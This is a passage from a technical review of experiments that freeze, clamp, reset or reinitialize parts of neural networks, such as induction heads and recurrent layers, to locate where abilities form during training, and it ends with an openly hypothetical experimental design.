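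The same clamping experiments accidentally produced a different algorithm. When the experimenters forced one head to attend only to the wrong label, the loss still fell, and it did so smoothly. The model had learned to copy both labels from the sequence and then subtract the wrong one. This "anti-induction" head has a strength of −1, so a search for heads with high positive strength would miss it.

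Less extreme versions of this head worked less well across different pairs of labels. The experimenters suspect that this is why the algorithm does not arise by itself with more than two labels, though they sometimes saw it in ordinary training with only two. The clamp forced the head into this role, so the result shows only that another algorithm is possible, and a freeze might not lead to it. But the result does give a practical way to look for one, by testing the frozen model and its twin on inputs that neither has seen. If their errors differ in kind, they may be using different algorithms even though their losses match.

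An experimenter can also suppress a function instead of intervening on a particular layer or head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* cites earlier work that did this in image networks and masked language models, mostly by adding a term to the loss. For induction, the added term could penalize attention in every head to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The penalty would also apply to heads that a freeze would leave free to develop this pattern.

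The two methods therefore test different things. If the transition doesn't happen under such a penalty, the model needs the pattern, but this doesn't show which head would have developed it. If the transition still happens, the model has learned another algorithm or a version of the pattern that the penalty misses, such as that of an anti-induction head. Penalizing a pattern can also interfere with other uses of the same heads, so a control run should penalize an unrelated pattern by a similar amount.

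### Retrieval that shifts from recurrent layers to attention

Shen and colleagues froze whole layers and measured what the others learned. Their main test model has 3.6 million weights and four layers, alternating between recurrent layers (a design called Kimi Delta Attention) and attention layers. The model reads five random digits followed by 64 or 8,192 spaces, and then has to repeat the digits. Training lasts 1,500 updates.

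To measure how much a layer contributes to retrieval, they use pairs of inputs that differ in a single digit. Let $m$ be the amount by which the model's output score for the correct digit exceeds its score for the digit in the other input. They replace the output of layer $\ell$ at the last position with its output from the other input and compute the margin again:

$$C_\ell = m - m_{\text{swapped}}.$$

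If the margin falls from 6 to 1, the layer's score is 5. The scores of several layers don't necessarily add up to the model's total ability.

In ordinary training, the recurrent layers came to dominate retrieval. Shen and colleagues froze both recurrent blocks, including their MLPs, at 24 points between the start of training and update 600, and kept training the rest of the model to the end. The attention layers' score rose sharply right after each freeze.

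The meaning of this rise depends on when the freeze began. If the recurrent blocks were frozen from the start, they never learned retrieval, so the attention layers took over a function that the recurrent layers normally dominate. If the recurrent blocks were frozen at update 500, they kept using whatever retrieval they had already learned. The attention layers then learned more than they otherwise would have, but retrieval did not necessarily leave the recurrent layers, so the two types of layer may be redundant.

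### Unfreezing the recurrent layers

In a second set of runs, Shen and colleagues unfroze the recurrent blocks at update 501. The attention layers' score then rose above its level in a run where the blocks stayed frozen if the freeze had begun before about update 125, and fell below that level if the freeze had begun later. In both cases, the change came almost immediately after unfreezing.

The proposed explanation is that a long enough freeze gives the attention layers a lead, which they keep and extend once the recurrent layers can learn again. After a shorter freeze, the recurrent layers are still ahead and become dominant again. The race view predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the view that either type of layer is strictly necessary.

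The turning point at update 125 may not be a critical moment in training. All the freezes ended at the same update, so those that began earlier also lasted longer. A freeze that began after update 100 lasted 400 updates. One that began after update 150 lasted 350, and the recurrent layers had trained for 50 more updates before it began. Either difference could decide which type of layer wins. An experimenter could separate them by varying the start of the freeze with its length fixed, then varying the length with the start fixed.

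Shen and colleagues also measured the gradients in the attention layers in ten runs with different seeds. While the recurrent layers stayed frozen, these gradients grew to about ten times their size in the unfrozen twin. The increase was much smaller in branches where they unfroze the recurrent layers after 50 updates. They note that the gap opened gradually. It could not have opened at once, because the two runs have identical weights, and therefore identical gradients, at the moment of the freeze.

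The tenfold ratio supports the idea that the recurrent layers normally remove the error that attention would otherwise learn from. But freezing any useful part of the model, even one unrelated to retrieval, could raise the ratio, because a model that has learned less usually has a higher loss and larger gradients throughout. The ratio can also grow because the gradient in the unfrozen twin shrinks. Attention layers with gradients ten times as large do not learn ten times as fast, since AdamW largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size.

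Shen and colleagues do not report the control experiment of freezing the attention layers. If the recurrent layers' score rose just as sharply with attention frozen, that would mean the two types hold each other back. If it hardly changed, that would mean the recurrent layers dominate without much interference from attention. Varying the data gives some indirect evidence. Attention became more important as the share of examples with the long gap increased. Since the recurrent layers initially tend to forget distant tokens, this is consistent with the model coming to rely on whichever type learns the given data faster.

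Shen and colleagues add the caveat that this competition is less of a problem in ordinary transformers. That caveat is about which type of layer wins, and their experiments don't test whether layers of the same type compete.

### An early freeze with lasting effects

Shen and colleagues applied the same idea to language models with up to 1 billion weights. They froze the recurrent blocks for about the first eleventh of training, then trained the whole model. The table compares these models with ordinary ones of the same size. RULER is a collection of long-text tests, many of which require finding a particular piece of information. Gated DeltaNet is another recurrent design.

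| Model | Loss, ordinary | Loss, early freeze | RULER, ordinary | RULER, early freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510 million weights | 3.055 | 3.046 | 25.3% | 29.4% |
| 1 billion weights | 2.874 | 2.868 | 32.8% | 36.0% |
| 400 million weights, Gated DeltaNet | 3.195 | 3.162 | 12.3% | 25.4% |

In the largest model, the early freeze lowered the loss by only 0.2% but raised the RULER score by a tenth. It also changed which layers do the retrieval, and comparing only the loss curves could miss this change.

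In the model with 510 million weights, Shen and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for retrieval. They restricted heads one after another to attending only to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, starting with the heads that seemed to matter least for distant information. In the ordinary model, retrieval collapsed only when they restricted the last of 12 groups of heads. In the model with the early freeze, it collapsed when they reached the last three groups. The recurrent layers did not regain the function, even though they could learn during ten elevenths of the training.

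These models all use one seed, so the smaller differences may be partly chance, although the RULER score rose in every comparison. Again, no run froze a different part of the model for the same period, so the improvement could come partly from slowing early learning in general rather than from giving attention a head start.

### Heads that change roles in untouched runs

A mechanism can also move without any intervention. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" after "The key to the cabinets". It follows one training run of Pythia-1b, a language model with 1 billion weights and public checkpoints, and ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410m.

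They measure each head's role in two ways. Let $G$ be the difference in log-probability between the correct and the incorrect verb. *Necessity* is the share of this difference that disappears when they replace the head's output by its average:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{averaged}}}{G}.$$

*Sufficiency* is how far the prediction moves towards the other verb when we replace the head's output with its output from a sentence with the other subject, such as "The keys". A value of 100% means that this replacement moves the prediction as far as swapping the subject itself.

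Pythia-1b learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried the information from the subject to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. In the final model, averaging out this head reduced $G$ from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. Accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, so the change of heads did not come with a new ability. None of the 11 runs had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

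Only part of the circuit moved. Yao and colleagues also identified the individual MLP units that process the subject's number. All 21 units found at step 18,000 were already in the larger set from step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Over training, these units shifted from feeding the head in layer 15 to feeding the one in layer 13.

Induction heads change as well. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three language models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates only some of its weights for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct token at least 50 times as much attention as a uniform baseline. The overlap between the first induction heads and the final ones is

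$$J = \frac{\text{heads in both sets}}{\text{heads in either set}},$$

and it was only 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, new heads joined and none dropped out. In the other two, strong early heads lost the pattern. One head in OLMoE went from 156 times the baseline to 1 time.

Some heads kept their role after losing the attention pattern. Xu removed heads and measured the change in accuracy on an induction test, using random heads from the same layers as controls.

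| Heads removed from the final model | What they attend to at the end | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Three former induction heads in Pythia | The first token of the text | +0.3 |
| A former induction head in OLMoE | The first token of the text | −0.3 |
| Another former induction head in OLMoE | The previous occurrence of the current token | −3.1 |
| A head in OLMoE that never did induction | The previous occurrence of the current token | −3.2 |

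The Pythia heads had left the circuit, since removing them soon after they formed had lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. The OLMoE head that now finds earlier occurrences still supports induction, although it no longer passes the test for an induction head. Overall accuracy on this task was only about 4 to 5% in the final models, so a loss of 3 points is most of it. An experimenter who looked only at attention scores would have mistaken this head's move to another step of the same mechanism for relocation.

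Each of these three models comes from a single training run, so we can't tell which heads would change roles in another run. Xu mentions that, in a smaller model trained with six seeds, different heads carried out a given function in different runs. The order of the data may matter less than the initial weights. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, changing only the data order made little or no difference to the findings, while changing the initialization altered some of them slightly.

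### Allowing for turnover in a freezing experiment

Because of turnover, tests at different points in training could correctly identify different layers. A curvature flag from when Pythia-1b learned agreement might point to layer 15, while removing heads from the final model would point to layer 13. An experimenter should therefore test the flag against heads that matter right after the transition and state which checkpoint the localization claim refers to.

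Turnover can also look like relocation. If someone freezes a head in layer 15 before the transition and examines the model only at the end, they can't attribute agreement in layer 13 to the freeze, because it also appears there in the ordinary run. Comparing the runs shortly after each has gone through the transition reduces this problem. If the frozen run goes through it much later, comparing both runs at the same step is useful too, since turnover may already have occurred in the ordinary run.

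Freezing a head after it has formed could also cause the opposite mistake. The freeze could stop the head from changing roles later, keeping in place a mechanism that would otherwise have moved. The head would then seem more important than it is in a model trained without the freeze.

### What relocation refutes

For a given model and dataset, one clear case of relocation is enough to refute the claim that the transition can happen only in the flagged part. Relocation doesn't refute the claim that the ordinary run used that part. A frozen head usually can't form the mechanism, so if the mechanism forms in another head, that is only weak evidence of where it would have formed without the freeze.

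Evidence for that claim has to come from runs in which the flagged part could learn. Suppose an experimenter makes ten forks for each condition, with different data orders, and counts where the induction head forms:

| Condition | Head A | Head B | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Matched control frozen | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Head A frozen | 0 | 8 | 2 |

In this invented case, A is the usual site at this stage of training, and B is the main alternative. The flag on A was correct, although the transition can happen without A. If the mechanism had formed in A in only two of the ten unfrozen forks, the flag would have been correct for one run but of little use for predicting the next. If freezing a control had moved the mechanism as often as freezing A did, the result would have supported the signature view.

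What the experimenter froze also limits the conclusion. The single-head runs show that the task doesn't need Head 3, but not that it can be learned without the second layer. Shen and colleagues froze every recurrent layer at once, so their result shows that attention layers can learn retrieval in place of recurrent ones, but not whether one attention layer can replace another. To test a claim about a single layer in a deep transformer, the experimenter has to freeze that whole layer and look for the mechanism in all the others.

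The part that learns a function first is not necessarily the part best suited to it. In Shen and colleagues' language models, the recurrent layers learned first in ordinary training, but the models retrieved information better when an early freeze let attention learn first.

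## What resetting and reinitializing add to freezing

Resetting a layer tests how much a normally trained network relies on what the layer learned, which freezing doesn't test. The experimenter lets the transition happen and then restores the layer's earlier weights. What this measures depends on whether training then continues.

| Intervention | Question |
|---|---|
| Freeze the part during a window | Does the part have to change in that window? |
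| Reset the part afterwards, without further training | Does the finished network depend on that change? |
| Reset the part and continue training | Can the network restore the ability, how fast, and in which part? |

Freezing and resetting the same part can give different results. In the earlier toy model with two competing components, freezing component A from the start only delays learning. But resetting A to its starting value of 0.2 after learning leaves the output at about 1% of the target, so the finished network depends on what A learned. Further training then restores the output.

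Resetting a head to a checkpoint just before the transition removes only what the head has learned since then, while ablating it also removes functions it had long before the transition.

### Ambient and critical layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced the layer-by-layer version of this test in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They trained image classifiers, replaced one layer's weights, kept all other layers in their final state and measured the error without retraining. In resetting, which they call re-initialization, the replacement weights came from an earlier checkpoint of the same run, often the one from before training. They also tested reinitializing, which uses a fresh random draw and which they call re-randomization.

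Zhang, Bengio and Singer call a layer *ambient* if resetting it barely raises the error and *critical* if resetting it raises the error sharply, often to the level of guessing. They set no numerical threshold because the contrast was usually obvious. In the journal version (2022), they replaced "ambient" with "robust".

Which layers were critical depended on the architecture. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that only the first layer was critical when reset to its initial weights. The upper layers became less sensitive as the network got wider, and more sensitive on a harder set of images. VGG networks, which stack convolutional layers without residual connections, had more critical layers, also near the input. In ResNets, which have residual connections, the critical blocks were spread throughout the network. ResNets consist of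 several stages that work at different image resolutions, and Zhang and colleagues compare each stage to a small network with its own sensitive lower layers.

The table gives error rates in percent for three ResNets on two image datasets. The "one block reset" column averages over all residual blocks except the first in each stage. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks in which they froze or removed all of those blocks at once.

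| Network | Unchanged | One block reset | Blocks frozen at random values | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet101, CIFAR10 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

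In the deepest network, resetting a single block raised the error on average by only 0.2 points on CIFAR10 and 0.7 on ImageNet. In the shallower networks, the effect varied widely between blocks. In ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average rise was 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.4 across blocks.

A layer that is ambient by itself may still belong to a group that the network needs. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient blocks of a trained ResNet152 together, the network performed badly. Resetting only every second one did much less harm. This resembles Bogoychev's finding that a translation model still works if either its attention or its MLPs are left untrained, but not if both are.

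The joint reset also shows that resetting and freezing can give different results. Networks trained from the start with the same blocks frozen did far better than networks whose blocks were reset after training. On CIFAR10, the frozen ResNet152 had an error of 9.17%, close to the 8.54% of the fully trained one. The damage from the joint reset therefore doesn't show that these blocks had to learn. The other layers come to rely on what the blocks learn in an ordinary run, but they learn to work without it when the blocks are frozen from the start.

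### Tests on speech transformers

In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) applied both tests to Conformers, which are speech recognition transformers with added convolution modules. Their three models had 10, 31 and 119 million weights, with 16 or 17 layers of equal size in the part that processes the sound. They trained each model five times on about 960 hours of speech and measured the share of words it got wrong.

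Models of all three sizes had ambient layers, and the larger models had more. In the largest, several layers could be given fresh random weights with almost no loss of accuracy in any of the five runs. Resetting a layer to its initial weights usually did slightly less harm than redrawing them at random, but both tests identified much the same layers. These models use convolutions and perform a different task from language models, so the pattern may not carry over.

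Zhou and colleagues also gave layers new random weights at several points during training. Early on, the ambient layers were scattered through the network, and they separated clearly from the critical layers only later. The labels "ambient" and "critical" therefore apply only to the checkpoint tested, and a layer that is ambient in the finished model may have been critical just after an early transition.

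The reset test could also be used to check statistics that flag layers. Zhou and colleagues compared its results with how far each layer's weights had moved from their initial values. In the largest Conformer, the attention weights moved more in the higher layers, which were also more likely to be critical. This pattern was weaker in the medium model and absent in the small one, and the convolution modules didn't show it at any model size. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between movement and sensitivity in the small digit classifier and only a weak one in a ResNet. Movement is therefore an unreliable guide to which layers the finished network depends on, and neither group tested curvature.

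The labels did help predict which layers can do with less training. Zhou and colleagues adapted a related speech model to a new kind of recording while leaving out half of the weights in selected layers. The word error rate was 6.6% when they did this to the four most ambient layers and 7.3% when they did it to the four most critical ones. Spreading a similar reduction over all layers also gave 6.6%, so choosing ambient layers was no more accurate than treating all layers alike.

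Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) used the test outside transformers, as one of their tools for studying simulated robots in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*.

### Damage without lost learning

Resetting part of a network to an earlier checkpoint can damage the network even if that part learned nothing useful after the checkpoint, because the other layers have adapted to its later weights and may not work well with the old ones. The two-weight network from earlier shows this *mismatch*. Suppose both weights equal 1 when the network first produces the correct output of 1, and noise in later training then moves them to $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$.

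| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reset $a$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reset $b$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reset both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network computes the same function at both checkpoints, yet resetting either weight alone ruins the output. An experimenter who reset only $a$ might conclude that $a$ had learned something essential between them. Resetting both weights shows that this is wrong, because it undoes more of the training but does less harm. However, a joint reset that does more harm than a single one doesn't rule out mismatch, which may still account for part of the damage from the single reset.

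Zhang and colleagues' digit classifier gives strong evidence that mismatch matters in practice. Resetting any layer above the first to its initial random weights did little harm to accuracy, but reinitializing any layer with new random weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Neither set of weights contains anything learned from the data, so lost learning cannot explain the difference. The other layers had probably adapted to the original random weights during training.

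The possible replacements for a part therefore differ both in how much learning they preserve and in how well they fit the other layers.

| Replacement | Learning it preserves | Fit with the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random draw | None | Only by chance |
| Initial weights of the same run | None | Partial, because the other layers started training next to them |
| Weights from just before the transition | Everything learned up to then | Usually better, because the other layers have had less time to change |

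To study a transition, it is usually best to reset the part to the checkpoint just before the transition. Redrawing its weights at random also removes what it learned earlier, so the resulting damage reveals little about the transition. If a redraw does as much harm as a return to the initial weights, the harm is unlikely to come from a mismatch between the rest of the model and those particular random values. But both could still do harm because the rest of the model has adapted to what the part later learned.

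Resetting a layer to a later checkpoint can do more harm than resetting it to an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues found that for many layers of a ResNet50 trained with weight decay and batch normalization, resetting to the initial weights did less harm than resetting to the weights after one pass through the data. On CIFAR10, some of these layers were further from their initial weights after that first pass than at the end of training, so their weights had apparently moved far away early on and then come part of the way back. Resetting a layer to a checkpoint from that early period could make it seem more important than it is.

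Resetting a layer can also create a mismatch with batch normalization, which rescales the layer's values using averages collected during training. After a reset, these averages may come from weights that the layer no longer has. This could be why Zhou and colleagues found Conformers with batch normalization more sensitive to resets than those with group normalization, which computes its averages separately for each input. Experimenters who reset a layer with batch normalization should therefore recompute the averages before measuring the damage.

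Residual connections should make mismatch less severe, because most of the signal can bypass the reset layer. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNets, the residual blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial weights also tolerated being redrawn at random, whereas the upper layers of the digit classifier tolerated only the reset. *Transformer Layers as Painters* hypothesizes that the middle layers of a transformer share a way of representing information, possibly because of residual connections. Mismatch can still matter in transformers, as Touchent and de la Clergerie's failed layer transplants show.

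The experimenter can estimate the size of the mismatch by resetting the same part across an equally long stretch of training after the transition, when the ability is stable. Suppose resetting a head across the transition lowers a model's accuracy from 99% to 40%. If resetting the head across the later stretch lowers accuracy only to 95%, ordinary drift is unlikely to explain most of the damage. The comparison is rough because weights usually change faster during a transition than after it. Resetting several matched controls across the transition shows whether the damage is specific to the flagged head.

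### Returning components to their state before an ability formed

In *Training, learning and inference*, Wang (2026) trained 13 small transformers with nanoGPT, a compact public program for training GPT-style language models, and tested a reset around the point where an ability formed. In each run, Wang identified the checkpoint at which the ability formed and the one immediately before it. In the later checkpoint, Wang replaced one of four components that write to the residual stream with its earlier version and kept the other three unchanged.

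Accuracy fell in all 52 cases, four per run. Putting the later version back restored the model's output exactly. Wang concludes that the trained model depends on the versions of its components that existed when the ability formed.

The result supports that conclusion but is weak evidence about location, because all four components passed the test in every run. Ranking them by how much accuracy dropped might have distinguished between them, but Wang reports only that accuracy fell. The paper also doesn't give the size of the models. The 52 cases are not independent, since each group of four comes from the same run.

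The experiment also does not show whether performance drops because the model loses what the swapped component learned or because the earlier weights do not match the rest of the model. Restoring the later weights confirms that the swap caused the drop, but any swap that damages the model would pass this check. Wang did not report a swap between two equally distant checkpoints after the ability had formed. Without that comparison, the drops are compatible with the necessity view, the race view and a change spread over all four components. Wang found the same dependence on trained versions in three image classifiers and three image generators, and this objection applies to those results too.

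In another experiment, on the effect of rewarding one ability more than others, Wang tested all 15 combinations of resetting one or more components to their earlier versions. Using this design to study how an ability forms would show whether resetting two components together ever does less harm than resetting just one of them, which would be a sign of mismatch.

### What happens when training continues

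Continuing to train after resetting part of a network can show whether the network can restore that part's function or has lost it permanently. The closest experiments on transformers provide evidence only about how networks recover, because they were not designed to study a transition.

In *All is Not Lost* (2025), Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen studied training spread over many computers, where a failure can erase a block of consecutive layers. They trained a language model with 500 million weights and 24 layers in six blocks, and simulated failures by giving each block a 16% chance of failing each hour. Training recovered most slowly when they filled the lost block with fresh random weights. Copying the previous block was clearly better, and averaging the weights of the two neighbouring blocks was better still.

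The lost block's training was gone in every case, so the speed of recovery depended heavily on what replaced it. A copied block may fit the surrounding layers better than a random one, which would agree with the idea that middle layers share a representation. But a copied block also brings trained functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a mismatch with neighboring layers. Blagoev and colleagues also derive a bound on how much a failure slows training. The bound grows with the squared difference between the outputs of the lost block and its replacement, and it assumes a convex loss, which transformers don't have.

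Recovery can also be incomplete. When blocks in a model with 1.5 billion weights failed repeatedly and were replaced with a weighted average of their neighbours, perplexity was 17.59 after 30,000 steps, compared with 16.07 without failures. Earlier work had found that reinitialization can instead improve generalization, and *When Does Re-initialization Work?* studies it for that purpose. A reset run that outperforms its twin may therefore have benefited for reasons unrelated to the ability under study.

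Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed individual units instead of whole layers. They started with models already trained to find names of people, places and organizations in text. In each model, they ranked the units by how strongly each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units from one model, DistilGPT2. The table gives F1 scores for finding all types of names.

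| Model and removal | Before | After removal | After 2 passes of retraining | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two passes through the data, even though removing certain units had destroyed nearly all of its ability. The finished network depended on those units but could do the task again after retraining. If a network recovers similarly after a flagged head is reset and kept frozen, that counts against the claim that no other part could learn the function.

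In the DistilGPT2 control, removing random units did more harm than removing the units ranked as having the strongest response, and recovery took longer. Lo and colleagues see this as evidence that quick recovery is specific to removing units that represent a concept. A simpler reading is that the ranking did not find the units this model needed most. Scores after targeted removal also rose above the original ones, which suggests that the model was still improving with extra training. A fork retrained in the same way without any removal would show how much of the gain came from the extra training.

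Lo and colleagues report that place names moved to earlier layers during retraining. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of strongly responding units fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers below rose from 14% to 20%. The evidence from DistilGPT2 is less clear. The paper gives two figures for the last layer's share in the intact model, 26% before targeted removal and 7% before random removal. A difference between training runs or an error in the tables could explain the gap. In DistilBERT, the units that took over had often responded to related words beforehand. If attention heads behave similarly, then when a head is reset, the head most likely to replace it is one that already has a similar function.

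### What relearning time measures

It is tempting to treat the time a network needs to relearn an ability as a measure of how hard the reset part's job is. But it also depends on how much of the rest of the mechanism is still in place. Take a network that multiplies an input of 1 by three weights, with a target of 1 and a starting value of 0.1 for each weight. Under gradient descent with very small steps, it takes these times to reach half the target:

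| Starting point | Time to reach half the target | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, or all three weights reset | 9.1 | 0% |
| Trained network with two weights reset | 2.1 | 77% |
| Trained network with one weight reset | 0.44 | 95% |

The output depends on all three weights, which are equally important. Yet after one weight is reset, the network recovers about 20 times as fast as it first learned, because the other two weights already supply a strong gradient. The plateau also disappears, as it did in the clamping experiments when all but one subcircuit of an induction head was supplied. Fast relearning is therefore not evidence that a part was unimportant, and a part may have contributed to the original abrupt transition even if relearning it doesn't produce a second one.

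To interpret a relearning time, the experimenter needs something to compare it with. If $R$ is the relearning time and $T$ the time the ordinary run took to go from the same earlier checkpoint to the transition, the share of time saved is

$$1 - \frac{R}{T}.$$

A value near 1 means that the rest of the network has kept most of what is needed to restore the ability. A value near 0 means that the network has little advantage over one in which every layer was reset. The value is negative if the trained layers hinder recovery. Comparing the flagged part with matched controls shows whether its function is unusually slow to restore, provided the learning rate is the same during $R$ and $T$.

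Recovery doesn't show that the reset part relearned its function. In the mismatch example, resetting $a$ to 1 leaves $b$ at 0.5. When both weights train again, $a$ rises only to about 1.20, while $b$ rises to about 0.83, so the weight that wasn't reset accounts for more of the recovery. Freezing the reset part in one fork and everything else in another would show which of them can restore the function alone.

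The optimizer can also affect relearning time in ways beyond clearing its averages. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports a test in which researchers edited the weights of a trained transformer without changing the function it computed, much as changing $a = b = 1$ to $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ leaves $ab$ unchanged. They then continued training with a fresh optimizer. Across seven runs of a model with 31 million weights, the edited versions finished with an average score of 23.54, compared with 23.27 for unedited copies that also had a fresh optimizer (lower is better). A method that rebalanced the weights during training removed the difference. The edit erased no learning, so a small difference in relearning time between a flagged part and its controls could come from how the reset changed the scale of the weights.

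## An experiment that would decide between the views

An experiment could distinguish the three views by choosing one head based on its curvature, freezing it in copies of the same run, and measuring the transition and the curvature again. The design below and its results are invented, and no one is known to have run the experiment.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, used a similar design for a different problem. They weakened the residual connections of small language models until the vectors of all tokens pointed in nearly the same direction and learning stopped. They then continued training copies of each collapsed network under different treatments. For two later tests, they recorded their predictions before the runs. Gradually restoring the connections made the vectors spread out again in all 18 networks. But every network whose vectors spread out after its connections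 were restored still ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy one. A statistic can therefore recover when the ability has not, so a test of a flagged head has to measure both.

### The model, the flag and the fork

The experiment uses the small two-layer model from *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. It is quick to repeat, since a training run of one million sequences took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The model is trained with Adam at a constant learning rate and without weight decay, which could shrink a frozen head. The constant rate also helps with the flag by avoiding curvature changes that follow the learning-rate schedule. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) found that curvature in language models falls during warmup and rises again when the rate decays.

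Each seed starts with an unmodified parent run. Its transition time $T$ is the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches 75% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row. The 75% threshold is halfway between the model's 50% plateau and a perfect score. All later times are multiples of $T$, because transitions don't come at the same step in every seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports small differences in transition timing between seeds of a language model.

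The candidates for the flag are the eight second-layer heads, since the order of the layers already determines that the induction head must form there. For each head $h$, the experimenter computes

$$r_h = \frac{\text{median of } \lambda_{\max}(H_h) \text{ over the five checkpoints nearest } T}{\text{median of } \lambda_{\max}(H_h) \text{ over the last five checkpoints up to } 0.5T}$$

on the same 1,000 sequences each time, and flags the head with the largest ratio. If no ratio reaches 2, the seed has no flag. The medians are there because the eigenvalue can swing widely between checkpoints, as it did in Billa's runs. The trace would be a poor choice for a ratio, because it can be zero or negative on a plateau. A head has only 2,048 weights, so the experimenter can compute its whole curvature block and avoid the error of a random estimate.

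The forks start at $0.5T$. If any second-layer head already has an induction strength above 0.1 at that point, they start at the last earlier checkpoint where none does.

### Seven arms

| Arm | Intervention | Period |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Only the number of processor threads differs | – |
| Flagged freeze | Freeze the flagged head | 0.5T to 3.5T |
| Matched freeze | Freeze another second-layer head | 0.5T to 3.5T |
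| Later freeze | Freeze the flagged head | 2T to 5T |
| Double freeze | Freeze the flagged head and its nearest rival | 0.5T to 3.5T |
| Complement freeze | Freeze everything except the flagged head | 0.5T to 3.5T |
| Reset | Return the flagged head to its weights from 0.5T, then train the whole model | at 2T |

All runs end at $5T$, so unfreezing at $3.5T$ leaves time to see whether a missing transition can still happen. The no-change arm measures how far rounding alone moves the transition or the flag.

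The experimenter freezes the flagged head first, because the rival is whichever head then takes over. If no head takes over, the rival is the second-strongest induction head of the parent run. The experimenter then draws the matched head at random from the remaining six.

To find the main induction head in each run, the experimenter removes seven second-layer heads at a time and sees which remaining head keeps accuracy highest. The experimenter should also remove each head individually, because attention scores alone could miss an important one. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), removing one head with low induction strength did serious damage, while removing any other single head had little effect.

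For the complement freeze, the experimenter also checks that the flagged head still receives enough gradient to learn. In 17 of Hofmann and Mäder's 18 collapsed networks, the gradient on the query and key weights was below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. An added loss term could not repair those networks, even though it produced large gradients on other weights. If the flagged head's query and key gradients are similarly small, a failed complement freeze provides no evidence about what the head could learn.

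A language model might be a better starting point for this arm. Wang and colleagues describe a two-layer model in which previous-token heads develop in one stage and induction heads in the next. Forking the training run between these stages would give the flagged head the input it needs.

### How many runs

With 20 seeds, the seven arms make 140 forks, and the 20 parents bring the total to 160 runs. Training them takes at most about three days on the same laptop if $T$ is no more than a million sequences. The curvature measurements take additional time.

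The seeds have to change the initial weights as well as the data order. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that the initial weights determined which of several competing induction circuits won in a simplified transformer. The boundaries between regions of initial weights that led to different winners were sharp, so a small disturbance could change the winner in a run that starts near a boundary. The analysis compares heads by role (flagged, matched or rival) instead of by number, because the flagged head may be Head 3 in one seed and Head 6 in another.

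With 20 pairs, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of two thirds of the standard deviation of the paired differences. It is less conclusive about whether freezing makes the transition impossible, because even if none of the 20 frozen runs makes the transition, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% limit).

Any parent run that never makes the transition has no $T$ and no flag, so the experimenter replaces it and reports how many runs were replaced. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), 14 of the 15 transformer seeds numbered 0 to 14 grokked, so a run can fail to make the transition even without an intervention.

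### Reading the statistic and the transition together

The experimenter remeasures the curvature of all eight second-layer heads in every arm, including frozen heads, whose curvature can still change. If the transition comes at a different time, the experimenter measures curvature at that time instead. If the transition does not occur, the experimenter looks for a rise in curvature throughout the freeze.

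The statistic *vanishes* if no head's ratio reaches 2, *moves* if another head has the largest ratio, and *stays* if the flagged head still has it. The transition *fails* if it does not happen before unfreezing. It *relocates* only if another head becomes a stronger induction head than it is in the no-change arm and the model depends on that head.

The table applies to the flagged freeze when the matched freeze has little effect.

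| | Statistic vanishes | Statistic moves | Statistic stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transition fails** | Necessity, strongest case | Necessity, unless the other head is still learning and needs more time | Necessity for the head, but the statistic does not depend on its learning |
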